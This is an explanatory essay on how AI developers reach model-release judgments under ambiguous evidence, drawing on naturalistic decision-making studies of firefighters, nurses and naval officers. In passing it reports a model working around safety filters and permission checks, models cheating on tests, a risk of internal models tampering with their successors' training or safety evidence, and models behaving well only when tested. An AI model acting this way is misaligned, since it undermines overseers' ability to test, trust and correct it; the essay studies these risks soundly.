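# How Frontier AI Safety Evaluators Make Release Judgments When the Evidence Is Ambiguous

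## What a release judgment is and who makes it

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the entire job of a junior researcher at the company. The model scored so well on the relevant tests that they could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on its employees' impressions of the model and a survey of 16 of them, concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the whole job, and released it.

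The details come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests and often the reasons for release. Anthropic made a release judgment in this case, which is a conclusion about whether to release a model, release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. Evaluators, who design, run or interpret the safety tests, supply much of the material for such a judgment, but often somebody else makes it.

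### What evaluators test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before release, evaluators run dangerous-capability tests, which measure the model's ability to do, or help someone do, things that might cause severe harm. The tests for Opus 4.6 covered weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. Some tests are automated and scored, while others need people. In an uplift trial, experimenters compare how well participants do a task with and without the model's help. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous assistance from the model and judge its responses.

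Evaluators sometimes test versions of a model that the public will not use. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in its training. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic included them because a refusal can hide an ability. It used the best score from any snapshot in its assessment.

Alignment tests check whether a model deceives its users, acts without permission or hides its actions from the people overseeing it. Evaluators look for this conduct in staged scenarios and in records of real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, reports that the model occasionally worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks while employees were using it. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs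 Anthropic monitored, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task.

Test results have consequences because companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

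Evaluators can't directly test whether a model has crossed the threshold, so they set tasks that should be easier than the threshold itself. If the model fails them, evaluators conclude that it is below the threshold, a finding called a rule-out. If it succeeds, it may or may not have crossed the threshold. OpenAI makes the same point in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. "Cannot rule out" therefore means only that evaluators could not establish that the model is below the threshold. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached that point on AI research, which is why Anthropic turned to its staff.

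Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely, regardless of what the model can do. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them), checks on who gets access, monitoring for misuse, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The research group GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's policy paired levels of capability with the protections they would require. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. Since rewriting the policy later that February, it has used the levels only to describe protections it already has, and no longer to prescribe controls for future models.

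### More choices than yes or no

A full release makes a model available to the general public, but frontier models are seldom released without filters. Anyone could use Opus 4.6, for example, but it came with some restrictions because it was released under ASL-3, which includes classifiers.

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released one underlying model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for everyone, with safeguards that passed requests on some topics to a weaker model. The safeguards took effect in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic admitted that they would catch some harmless requests, and presented this as a trade-off for releasing the model "both safely and quickly". Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic has kept this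 arrangement, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version.

When a model has two forms, much of the release decision is about who may use the model for what. Anthropic can also adjust the limits for each topic. It lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for security flaws, but it kept a wide safety margin when restricting other cyber requests because the model had become better at attacks.

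A company can also keep a model for its own staff. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes two unreleased successors to Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers were using the stronger one, Model 2, heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Internal use carries its own risk. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the company expects that threshold to apply first inside AI developers, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about its own safety.

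Delay gives a company time to improve its safeguards. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same day, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was delaying a frontier model by six weeks to give researchers time to develop new protections. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

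Shelving a model means dropping its planned release altogether. Under its rules, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further safeguards bring the risk down, and it shelves the model if none can.

### Who decides

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a decision chain. For Opus 4.6, three specialist teams (biology, cyber and the newly formed Takeoff Intel) tested the model and summarised their findings in a capability report. A separate Alignment Stress Testing team then reviewed and criticised the report. Both the report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy. Evidence kept arriving in the meantime, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. Takeoff Intel issued a last version of the report, and the stress-testing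 team commented again. The two executives then made the formal decision, which was about which ASL safeguards the model needed, and the release followed from that.

This was the procedure under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company replaced the same month. Under the current version, 3.4, in force since July 2026, the main document is a Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones and appears every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, and colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The current policy specifies "comprehensive internal feedback" but does not require one named team to challenge the draft, though Anthropic may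 well have kept the team's role in practice.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk that other developers already create. This requirement is sensible because every company in a race can make that argument.

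Anthropic can release new models between Risk Reports. Each public release has its own system card, and Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer has considerable individual discretion, both approving the relevant deployment decisions and deciding how to interpret the policy where its meaning is unclear.

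Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about deployment, and the company's leadership decides. Before the decision, staff compare automated test results with levels they set beforehand, add evidence such as expert red teaming, and form what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has reached a threshold. If OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons, drawing on the group's recommendations, and notes the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

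Google DeepMind's chain of approval is harder to follow from outside. In its update on responsible AI, Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. There is also an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The rules come from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to a summary by ConductAtlas, staff who have prepared safeguards for a dangerous capability must write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest version overall but says that its governance section is thin and that it relies on internal judgment with few checks.

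That last criticism applies beyond Google. Outside experts may advise any of the three companies, but insiders give the final approval. Anthropic requires a full external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Even then, the reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, when the executives have already approved it.

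### Two questions

The evaluator asks what the model can do and how it will behave, which are factual questions even when nobody can answer them well. The decider determines how much risk is acceptable, and in exchange for what. On paper, OpenAI separates these tasks. Staff estimate the probability and severity of harm in the risk analysis, and "acceptance" is a separate step. Anthropic likewise requires its Risk Reports to assess each threat and then explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

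In practice, an evaluator who writes that a model "does not cross" a threshold has already judged how much doubt is tolerable, which is a judgment about acceptable risk. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below its higher weapons threshold but admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty". The uncertainty came partly from restrictions on information, which limited Anthropic's understanding of who might misuse the model and how. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that approach, Anthropic might have treated Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold on the same evidence.

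The people who decide on a release can also make it matter less whether a model has crossed a threshold, by meeting the stricter requirements anyway. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the research threshold, Anthropic would have had to show in writing that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. It wrote a report to that standard anyway. It concluded, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but still applied the tighter biology safeguards it had chosen for the previous model. When strong safeguards are already in place, the company may spend less time on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

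Under this division of labour, the person who decides on release still faces other pressures. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and its chief executive is responsible for both.

### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders know these deliberations mainly through documents that the companies write after deciding, such as the system card published with the model. Readers cannot tell which of the stated reasons influenced the decision and which somebody thought of later. In its account of the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic says that the stress-testing team criticised the capability report, but not what the team objected to or whether the objections changed anyone's mind.

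The companies do disclose awkward facts. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing it. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out the research threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". An October 2024 entry on the same page says that, under the first version of the policy, the company finished one round of evaluations three days late and ran some tests without basic prompting techniques that can raise a model's score. Such admissions are fairly good evidence that the events happened, since a company has little reason to invent them, but poor evidence of how often such things happen. Anthropic also made its own judgment that the risk from its lapses was minimal.

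Risk Reports go further in some respects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes how the company reviews models before its own staff use them, when no system card is required. The public version has redactions, which the policy permits for legal, commercial, safety and privacy reasons, among others. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. Press coverage is often based on the same documents. For example, SC Media's item on Model 2 summarizes another outlet's article about Anthropic's own report.

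Outside reviewers get closer, though in the clearest recent case they too worked from a written report. Three researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, assessed part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the internal version of the report and that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. After an Anthropic announcement describing deeper access for independent evaluators, they expect future reviews to have different terms.

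## How firefighters, nurses and military commanders decide

There appears to be no published study in which researchers watched evaluators reach a release judgment. But since the 1980s, psychologists have studied firefighters, nurses and naval officers, who also have to act on incomplete evidence when a mistake can cost lives. Their field is naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings with uncertainty, time pressure and high stakes.

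Earlier research on decisions took place mostly in laboratories. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) reports that researchers gave novices artificial tasks and measured how far they fell short of a mathematically optimal answer. A good decision maker was supposed to list the options, compare their strengths and weaknesses, and pick the best. The US Army spent the 1970s and 1980s trying to build training and decision aids on that idea, with disappointing results. In 1985, its research institute began funding studies of experts instead. Klein ran several of those studies himself, so he is not a neutral source on this history.

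### One option at a time

One of the first studies was of officers who command crews at fires. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports on interviews held in 1985 with 26 officers, who had 23 years' experience on average and at least 12 each. The researchers guessed that commanders had no time to weigh a full list of options and would compare just two.

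Each officer described a difficult or unusual incident, usually from the past year. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went back through it, asking what the officer had seen and wanted to achieve, what else they had considered, and where a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. A session took about two hours. In 32 incidents, the researchers identified 156 decision points, or moments when the officer could have done something else.

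The officers seldom thought they had made a decision. Most could not name an alternative when asked, so the interviewers suggested things a novice might try, and the officers insisted they had never considered them. At over 80% of the decision points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. Officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of the decision points, and they usually chose between them on a single consideration. For example, one officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose to use a ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

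The researchers had guessed that officers would compare only two options. They thought this was radical, but it "turned out to be too conservative". The 12% figure depends on how they counted, and would have been higher if they had included only the moments that the officers themselves saw as choices. But their interview method would tend to raise the figure, because they asked first for rules and deliberate comparisons and looked for other explanations only when the officer could offer neither.

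### From recognition to action

Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. In the model, an expert picks up cues and recognises a type of situation. Recognising the type gives the expert expectations about what will happen next, a sense of which cues matter and which goals are realistic, and a typical action. If there is time, the expert checks the action by imagining how it would unfold, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the action seems to work, the expert adopts it at once. If the expert spots a flaw, they try to repair it, and if they can't, they reject the action and turn to the next most typical one.

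A fire in December 1981 illustrates most of these steps. A captain drove through heavy snow to a suspected basement fire in a four-storey apartment building. He saw no smoke or flames from the front. He knew this type of building, so he went round the side to the basement, where he found flames climbing the clothes chute. He recognised a vertical fire, which firefighters try to hit from above. He expected it to be small because he assumed someone had phoned soon after it started and his crew had arrived about five minutes later. His goal was to put the fire out, and the typical action was to take a hose to the second floor. He did not consider evacuating the building.

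Reports then came back that the fire had passed the first floor, then the second, then the third. The captain returned to the front and saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. He pictured how the fire must have gone up the chute, hit the ceiling at the top and spread along the corridor towards him. His goal changed from putting out the fire to getting people out. He sent a crew to search the fourth floor, called for reinforcements and set about protecting the front staircase, which had hardly mattered until then. About twenty people got out. Klein and colleagues criticise his incomplete first inspection and say that his attempts to correct course came too late.

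A rescue from the same study shows mental simulation more clearly. A semi-conscious woman was lying face down across the metal supports of a motorway sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The lieutenant in charge first considered the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew, while attaching the harness from behind would strain her back. He then rejected a rescue strap, which had the same drawback. He also rejected other ways of using the strap because he could not have explained them simply enough to his crew. His fourth idea was a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. It had one buckle and would go on from behind. This all took him less than a minute, and he never compared two options with each other.

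A fire lieutenant trying to rescue a woman imagined how each of four options would work. He found real faults in the first three but missed an obvious one in the fourth, a belt designed to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. The woman slid straight through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Tying a rope to her wrists would have worked better, but the lieutenant thought of that only afterwards.

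The approach helps in an emergency because the commander always has an action ready. The commander looks for the first option that works, which may not be the best one. The approach also depends on experience. A later study of fire commanders found that novices deliberated more over their options than experts did, and that commanders deliberated more often about what was happening than about what to do.

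### Cues that experts cannot name

Recognition is hard to study because experts often can't explain it. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) with Klein to find out where they disagreed. The article describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, but when the researchers Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked about particular babies, they described a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A related project confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and produced a training programme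 based on them.

The method is called cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews that identify the cues and circumstances behind an expert's judgment. The fireground interviews were an early example. The interviewer asks what the person saw, heard and expected at a given moment, and avoids asking for a general theory of how they decide. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) explains that the steps of a skill become automatic with practice and experts lose track of them. As a result, experts' accounts of their own strategies are often incomplete and sometimes wrong.

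Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, describes the procedure more fully. She interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals about necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the newborns who develop it. She asked for one case in which the nurse correctly suspected the disease, one in which the suspicion was wrong, and one in which the nurse missed the early signs. She put each case on a timeline and marked every point at which the nurse's assessment changed, 117 in all. She also counted the signs the nurses mentioned at each level of concern.

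Textbooks of the time listed the signs without separating early from late. The nurses had a more useful approach, which was to match their response to the signs they saw. One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, made an experienced nurse suspicious but not alarmed, because almost every baby in the unit shows some of them at some point. She would check the baby's chart for a harmless explanation and watch for signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity. If several digestive signs appeared along with signs of infection, she would usually call a doctor, who might stop the baby's feeds. A hard or discoloured abdomen meant the baby needed help immediately.

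### When the first account stops fitting

An expert who knows what should happen next can notice when something else happens. At a factory fire in the fireground study, the commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If he had been hitting the heart of the fire, the smoke would have turned white within 30 to 60 seconds. It stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

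Sometimes the expert notices the mismatch without being able to explain it. A fire captain took his crew into a house and sprayed water on the flames they could see. The room stayed hot when it should have cooled, and it was strangely quiet. He ordered his men out, and soon afterwards part of the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", while the researchers thought he had reacted to a pattern of heat, sound and response to water that did not match any fire he knew.

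Klein says that if experts have time, they next build a story that would explain all the facts. If more than one story is possible, they judge which is the most consistent and plausible. The captain at the apartment building did this when he worked out the path of the fire from the basement to the fourth floor. The method can't help when the crucial evidence is out of sight. In another incident, two senior officers went upstairs in a converted mansion, 95% sure that the fire there was out. It had spread down inside a wall, and they found out when they saw it coming up the only staircase.

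In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the most technologically advanced ships in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. A congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress might have contributed to the error, and the Navy then started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The disaster also helped to create the field of naturalistic decision making, which grew out of a 1989 meeting where thirty researchers compared their findings on firefighters, nuclear plant operators, military officers and others.

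Navy researchers found that officers thought much as fire commanders do. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports an analysis of how a ship's captain and tactical officer assess possible threats. In 87% of the information exchanges that went into these assessments, the officers matched what they saw to something they had met before, and in 12% they constructed a story to explain unfamiliar events. They almost always chose an action by recognising which of their existing tactics applied under the rules of engagement.

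But recognition failed experienced teams in difficult simulations. Under time pressure, with many ambiguous aircraft around them, they confused one aircraft with another and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the exercise, regardless of new information. An officer who has decided that an aircraft is hostile can easily read the next piece of ambiguous evidence as another sign of hostility.

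The programme designed a set of displays to counter these errors. One display listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, any missing information, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept the assessment. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for instance, the officer might have to assume that it was armed, which a friendly plane could perhaps check. Eight expert teams tried an early version, each running two simulated missions with the new displays and two without. With the displays, the teams needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early on, and took more defensive action against imminent threats. The results are encouraging, although Morrison and colleagues could not tell which displays had helped. None of the three measures counts harmless aircraft mistaken for hostile ones, which was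 the error on the Vincennes.

### Slower decisions and larger teams

Most of the fireground decisions took less than a minute, and recognition may matter less when people have longer. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, studied the teams that manage large forest fires. Two observers lived with the firefighters for eight days while some 4,000 people fought fires across more than 25,000 acres. The analysis covered 110 decision points from 17 commanders, and the median decision took between five minutes and an hour.

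As they expected, they found less recognition than in the city. At 51% of the decision points, commanders recognised both the situation and what to do about it, without comparing alternatives for either. Commanders compared options at 45% of the points. They did so for 38% of decisions within their own job, such as where to build a fire line, and for 61% of organisational decisions, which involved negotiating over resources, managing staff or anticipating how another team would react.

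Taynor and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise, since the commanders had learned to fight fires before they learned to run organisations. But the study can't rule out another explanation, that a decision affecting several groups may need an open comparison of options because those groups want different things, however experienced the person in charge is.

The commanders also used recent information from other people at 88% of the decision points. The team held planning meetings twice a day, partly to collect criticism of a plan so that they could improve it. They could therefore examine a favoured option thoroughly without comparing it with another.

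In one case in the original fireground study, the commanders had never seen a fire like the one they faced, so their experience was of almost no use. A tank at an oil pumping station ruptured in midwinter and caught fire, and companies from six small towns arrived to find flames over 50 feet high. The commanders argued over options and took few actions for two days, then spent the third day just planning. All nine decisions in the study that took longer than five minutes came from this fire. The firefighters eventually brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of this size and immediately saw what to do.

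### How far to trust these studies

Much of the evidence comes from memory. Four of the fireground incidents were more than five years old, and the captain whose floor collapsed was recalling a fire from ten years before. The report gives two versions of that event. In one, the floor fell within a minute of the crew's evacuation. In the other, the captain was still inside looking for a man he believed was missing, and escaped through a window. Klein and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that "we do not present our data as firm evidence" for the model. They also had no formal check on whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

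The forest fire study is stronger in both respects. Its observers were present for many of the events, and two coders working independently mostly agreed. But the researchers questioned commanders as they were deciding in only five of the 110 cases, and conducted over half of the interviews three or five months later.

Another weakness is how these studies choose their experts. Researchers in this field mostly identify experts by their colleagues' opinions, as Kahneman and Klein acknowledge. Larrick and Feiler warn that a person can reason impressively without getting better results, and give the example of an astrologer who is consistent, eloquent and wrong. Militello's experienced nurses had at least five years in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had nominated them as experts. To her surprise, she found few differences between them and nurses who had worked there for one to three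 years. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the skill. The managers' nominations may also have been a poor guide to skill.

Few of the studies compare an expert's choice with an objectively best answer. Many of these jobs have no such answer, and Klein says researchers treat the experts' own strategies as the standard. The studies are therefore better evidence of how experts think than of how often they are right. The fireground researchers deliberately did not assess whether decisions were correct, though they did find errors of judgment. Militello asked nurses about false alarms and missed cases, which is better than collecting only successes, but she did not measure how often either occurred.

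### How a release review differs

Fire commanders compare few options partly because they must act quickly. Evaluators have deadlines too, but a release review normally lasts long enough for people to write reports, criticise them and consult outsiders, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6. That gives evaluators time to compare several options, so time pressure is a weaker reason for considering only one than it was for the lieutenant at the motorway sign.

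A release review also involves more people, which makes it more like managing a forest fire than a house fire. It probably has most in common with the organisational decisions, in which commanders usually compared their options.

The cues in AI release decisions differ in kind from those in firefighting and nursing. Firefighters feel heat and see smoke change colour, and nurses look at the baby. Evaluators who read a model's outputs or question it themselves have something like this direct contact, but executives mostly see scores, summaries and other people's conclusions. A commander who hears by radio that a roof feels spongy can at least connect the report with roofs he has stood on. An executive may have no such experience of the tests.

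Release evaluators may differ most from these professions in the feedback they get. The commander at the factory learned within a minute that his hoses were missing the fire, and the neonatal nurses had blood tests to confirm or refute their suspicions. After a release, misuse may take months to appear, or may happen where the company can't see it. If the company withholds the model, it never learns what harm the release would have done. Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition depends on a predictable setting and the chance to learn its patterns, which is difficult when feedback is slow or missing.

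It is still plausible that evaluators use recognition. Someone reviewing a new model might see it as a slightly better version of the last one, think first of shipping it with the same safeguards, and then look for reasons that wouldn't work. This is an inference from other professions, and nobody has documented it at an AI company. Anthropic did reuse earlier biology safeguards for Mythos 5.1, but its staff could have chosen them by carefully comparing several options. Interviews like Militello's, about particular models and including cases that evaluators got wrong, could help show which method they used.

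If evaluators do decide this way, the method should work best when the new model is similar to the last one. A model with an unfamiliar ability could put them in a position more like that of the firefighters at the pumping station, and there may be no consultants who have seen that ability before.

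## Which of an evaluator's intuitions deserve trust

Long experience gives firefighters and neonatal nurses many intuitions worth trusting, but it does not do so in every job. Kahneman and Klein compare a fire commander who senses that a building is unstable with a trader who senses that a share price will rise. Both may feel equally sure, but the commander is more believable because burning buildings probably give early signs of collapse that a person can learn, whereas a share price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Their 2009 article develops this contrast into a test of when to trust an expert's intuition, and the test can be applied to each part of an evaluator's work.

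### When intuition is a skill

The argument starts with the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings up something in the expert's memory, and that memory supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is seriously ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

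If intuition is recognition, it can be trusted only where the setting contains cues that reliably indicate what is true or what will happen, a property called environmental validity. The cues don't have to make the outcome certain. Poker has high validity because good bets pay off over time, even though any one of them can lose. Long-term political forecasting has almost no validity. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent fifteen years studying experts who made such forecasts and found them no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, which they consider impossible, rather than to the experts.

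The expert also needs enough opportunity to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler add that the practice has to stay difficult. A doctor who sees only simple cases for 10,000 hours will stop improving long before the end.

The expert's own confidence does not show that either condition holds. Unskilled intuitions also come from memory, and they feel the same as skilled ones. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of students at universities such as Harvard and MIT give the first answer that comes to mind, that the ball costs 10 cents, though a moment's checking would show that it costs 5. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

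Confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, regardless of how good it is. Several weak reports that repeat one another can therefore make a person very sure, and five test results that share the same flaw might do the same to an evaluator. Kahneman felt this kind of confidence as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, when he interviewed candidates for officer training and believed he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt he understood each new candidate.

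Trust in an intuition should depend on whether the setting has valid cues and whether the evaluator has had the chance to learn them. This can be hard to determine in a new field. Tetlock needed fifteen years to show that political forecasters were failing, and frontier AI evaluation is younger than that.

### Feedback that misleads

Experience can also produce wrong intuitions, and the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings where this tends to happen "wicked." Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, and his intuition seemed better the more patients he examined.

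The physician caused the outcome he predicted, but a company that acts on an evaluator's warning may prevent the one she warned about. Suppose an evaluator warns against five of twenty models. Her company withholds those five, and the other fifteen cause no disaster. Her record looks perfect, but if each model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, someone who picked five at random would have an 86% chance of the same record. The company can't tell whether she has any skill without knowing what the five models would have done, which it can't observe because it never released them.

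If a rival later releases a similar model, the company would learn something from the outcome, although the rival's safeguards and customers will differ. Releasing a model with strong safeguards also leaves doubt, because if nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. Evaluators could see years of uneventful releases and conclude that their standards were about right, when much looser standards might have had the same result.

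### Good at one part of the job

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are better at some parts of their work than others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors can be expert at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Success at one task can make people too confident at another. An evaluator who is right every week about why a test failed could easily feel just as sure about what the model will do after release.

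Kahneman and Klein still differ on several points, including their hunches about how often intuition fails. Both accept that simple statistical rules often beat experts when the cues are weak. But when an organisation struggles to introduce such a rule, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees a reason to doubt formal methods.

They also have different experts in mind. Klein has mostly studied people who work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes, and who seem to know their limits. A structural engineer, for example, will send an unfamiliar problem to a colleague who knows more about it. Kahneman thinks more about financial and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and very little on long-term ones. AI evaluators seem closer to Kahneman's analysts, because they can quickly learn whether a test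 was faulty but may never learn whether a release was wise.

The table applies the two conditions to five things evaluators do. The ratings are inferences, because there appears to be no published measurement of how accurate evaluators are at these tasks.

| Task | Valid cues | Speed of feedback | Resulting trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a broken test in a transcript | Strong: error messages, missing files, leaked answers | Minutes to days, by repairing the test and running it again | High |
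| Judging whether a safeguard will be bypassed | Good for known attacks, weak for new ones | Fast if an attack works, slow or absent if none does | High for "I can get past this", low for "nobody will" |
| Predicting what better scaffolds will add | Some, from earlier models and tools | Days to weeks if someone builds the scaffold, otherwise none | Moderate for small changes, low for new designs |
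| Predicting how a misaligned model would behave | Weak: staged scenarios and few real cases | Slow, and possibly misleading | Low, but useful for suggesting tests |
| Estimating the chance of catastrophe | Almost none | None until a catastrophe happens | Very low for any exact figure |

A transcript is the full record of what a model did during a test. If the model failed a hacking task because the test machine had no network connection, the transcript will show the connection errors, and an evaluator can fix the connection and rerun the task. Transcripts can also show that a model succeeded by cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 that found many cases of cheating.

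A specialist's intuition that a safeguard is weak deserves more trust than an intuition that it will hold, because the specialist can prove a filter is weak by getting past it. Judging that the filter will hold means predicting that many strangers will fail to get past it over many months, and a week of failed attacks is only limited support for that.

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a way of working through long tasks. Evaluators need to guess what better scaffolds would add because users may build them after release. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, considered whether AI agents could organise a child's birthday party without help. She marked the question as unclear because she thought they might manage it, but only with a more elaborate and expensive setup than anyone would want to use for a party. An evaluator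 can settle such a question by building the scaffold, but can only test designs that someone has thought of.

Misaligned behaviour is harder to judge because test results may be misleading. If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in the test, the evaluator will trust it more after each good result. Testing would then be what Hogarth calls a wicked environment, where misleading feedback produces bad intuitions.

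### Developers misjudged their own speed

The clearest direct evidence on how well people judge AI from using it comes from a trial at METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 software developers doing 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

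The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. But they took 19% longer when they could use it. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists predicted a 39% saving, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The measured times came from the developers' own reports for each task, though most also recorded their screens.

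The same developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times whether or not they could use AI. This looks like fractionated expertise. Developers get plenty of practice at predicting task length because they find out how long each task took when they finish it. But they get almost no feedback on how AI changes that time, since they never see how long the same task would have taken with AI if they worked without it, or the reverse.

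Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For instance, developers were too optimistic about AI and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that AI could help them less. The researchers warn against assuming that AI slows developers in general, and the tools they tested are now well out of date.

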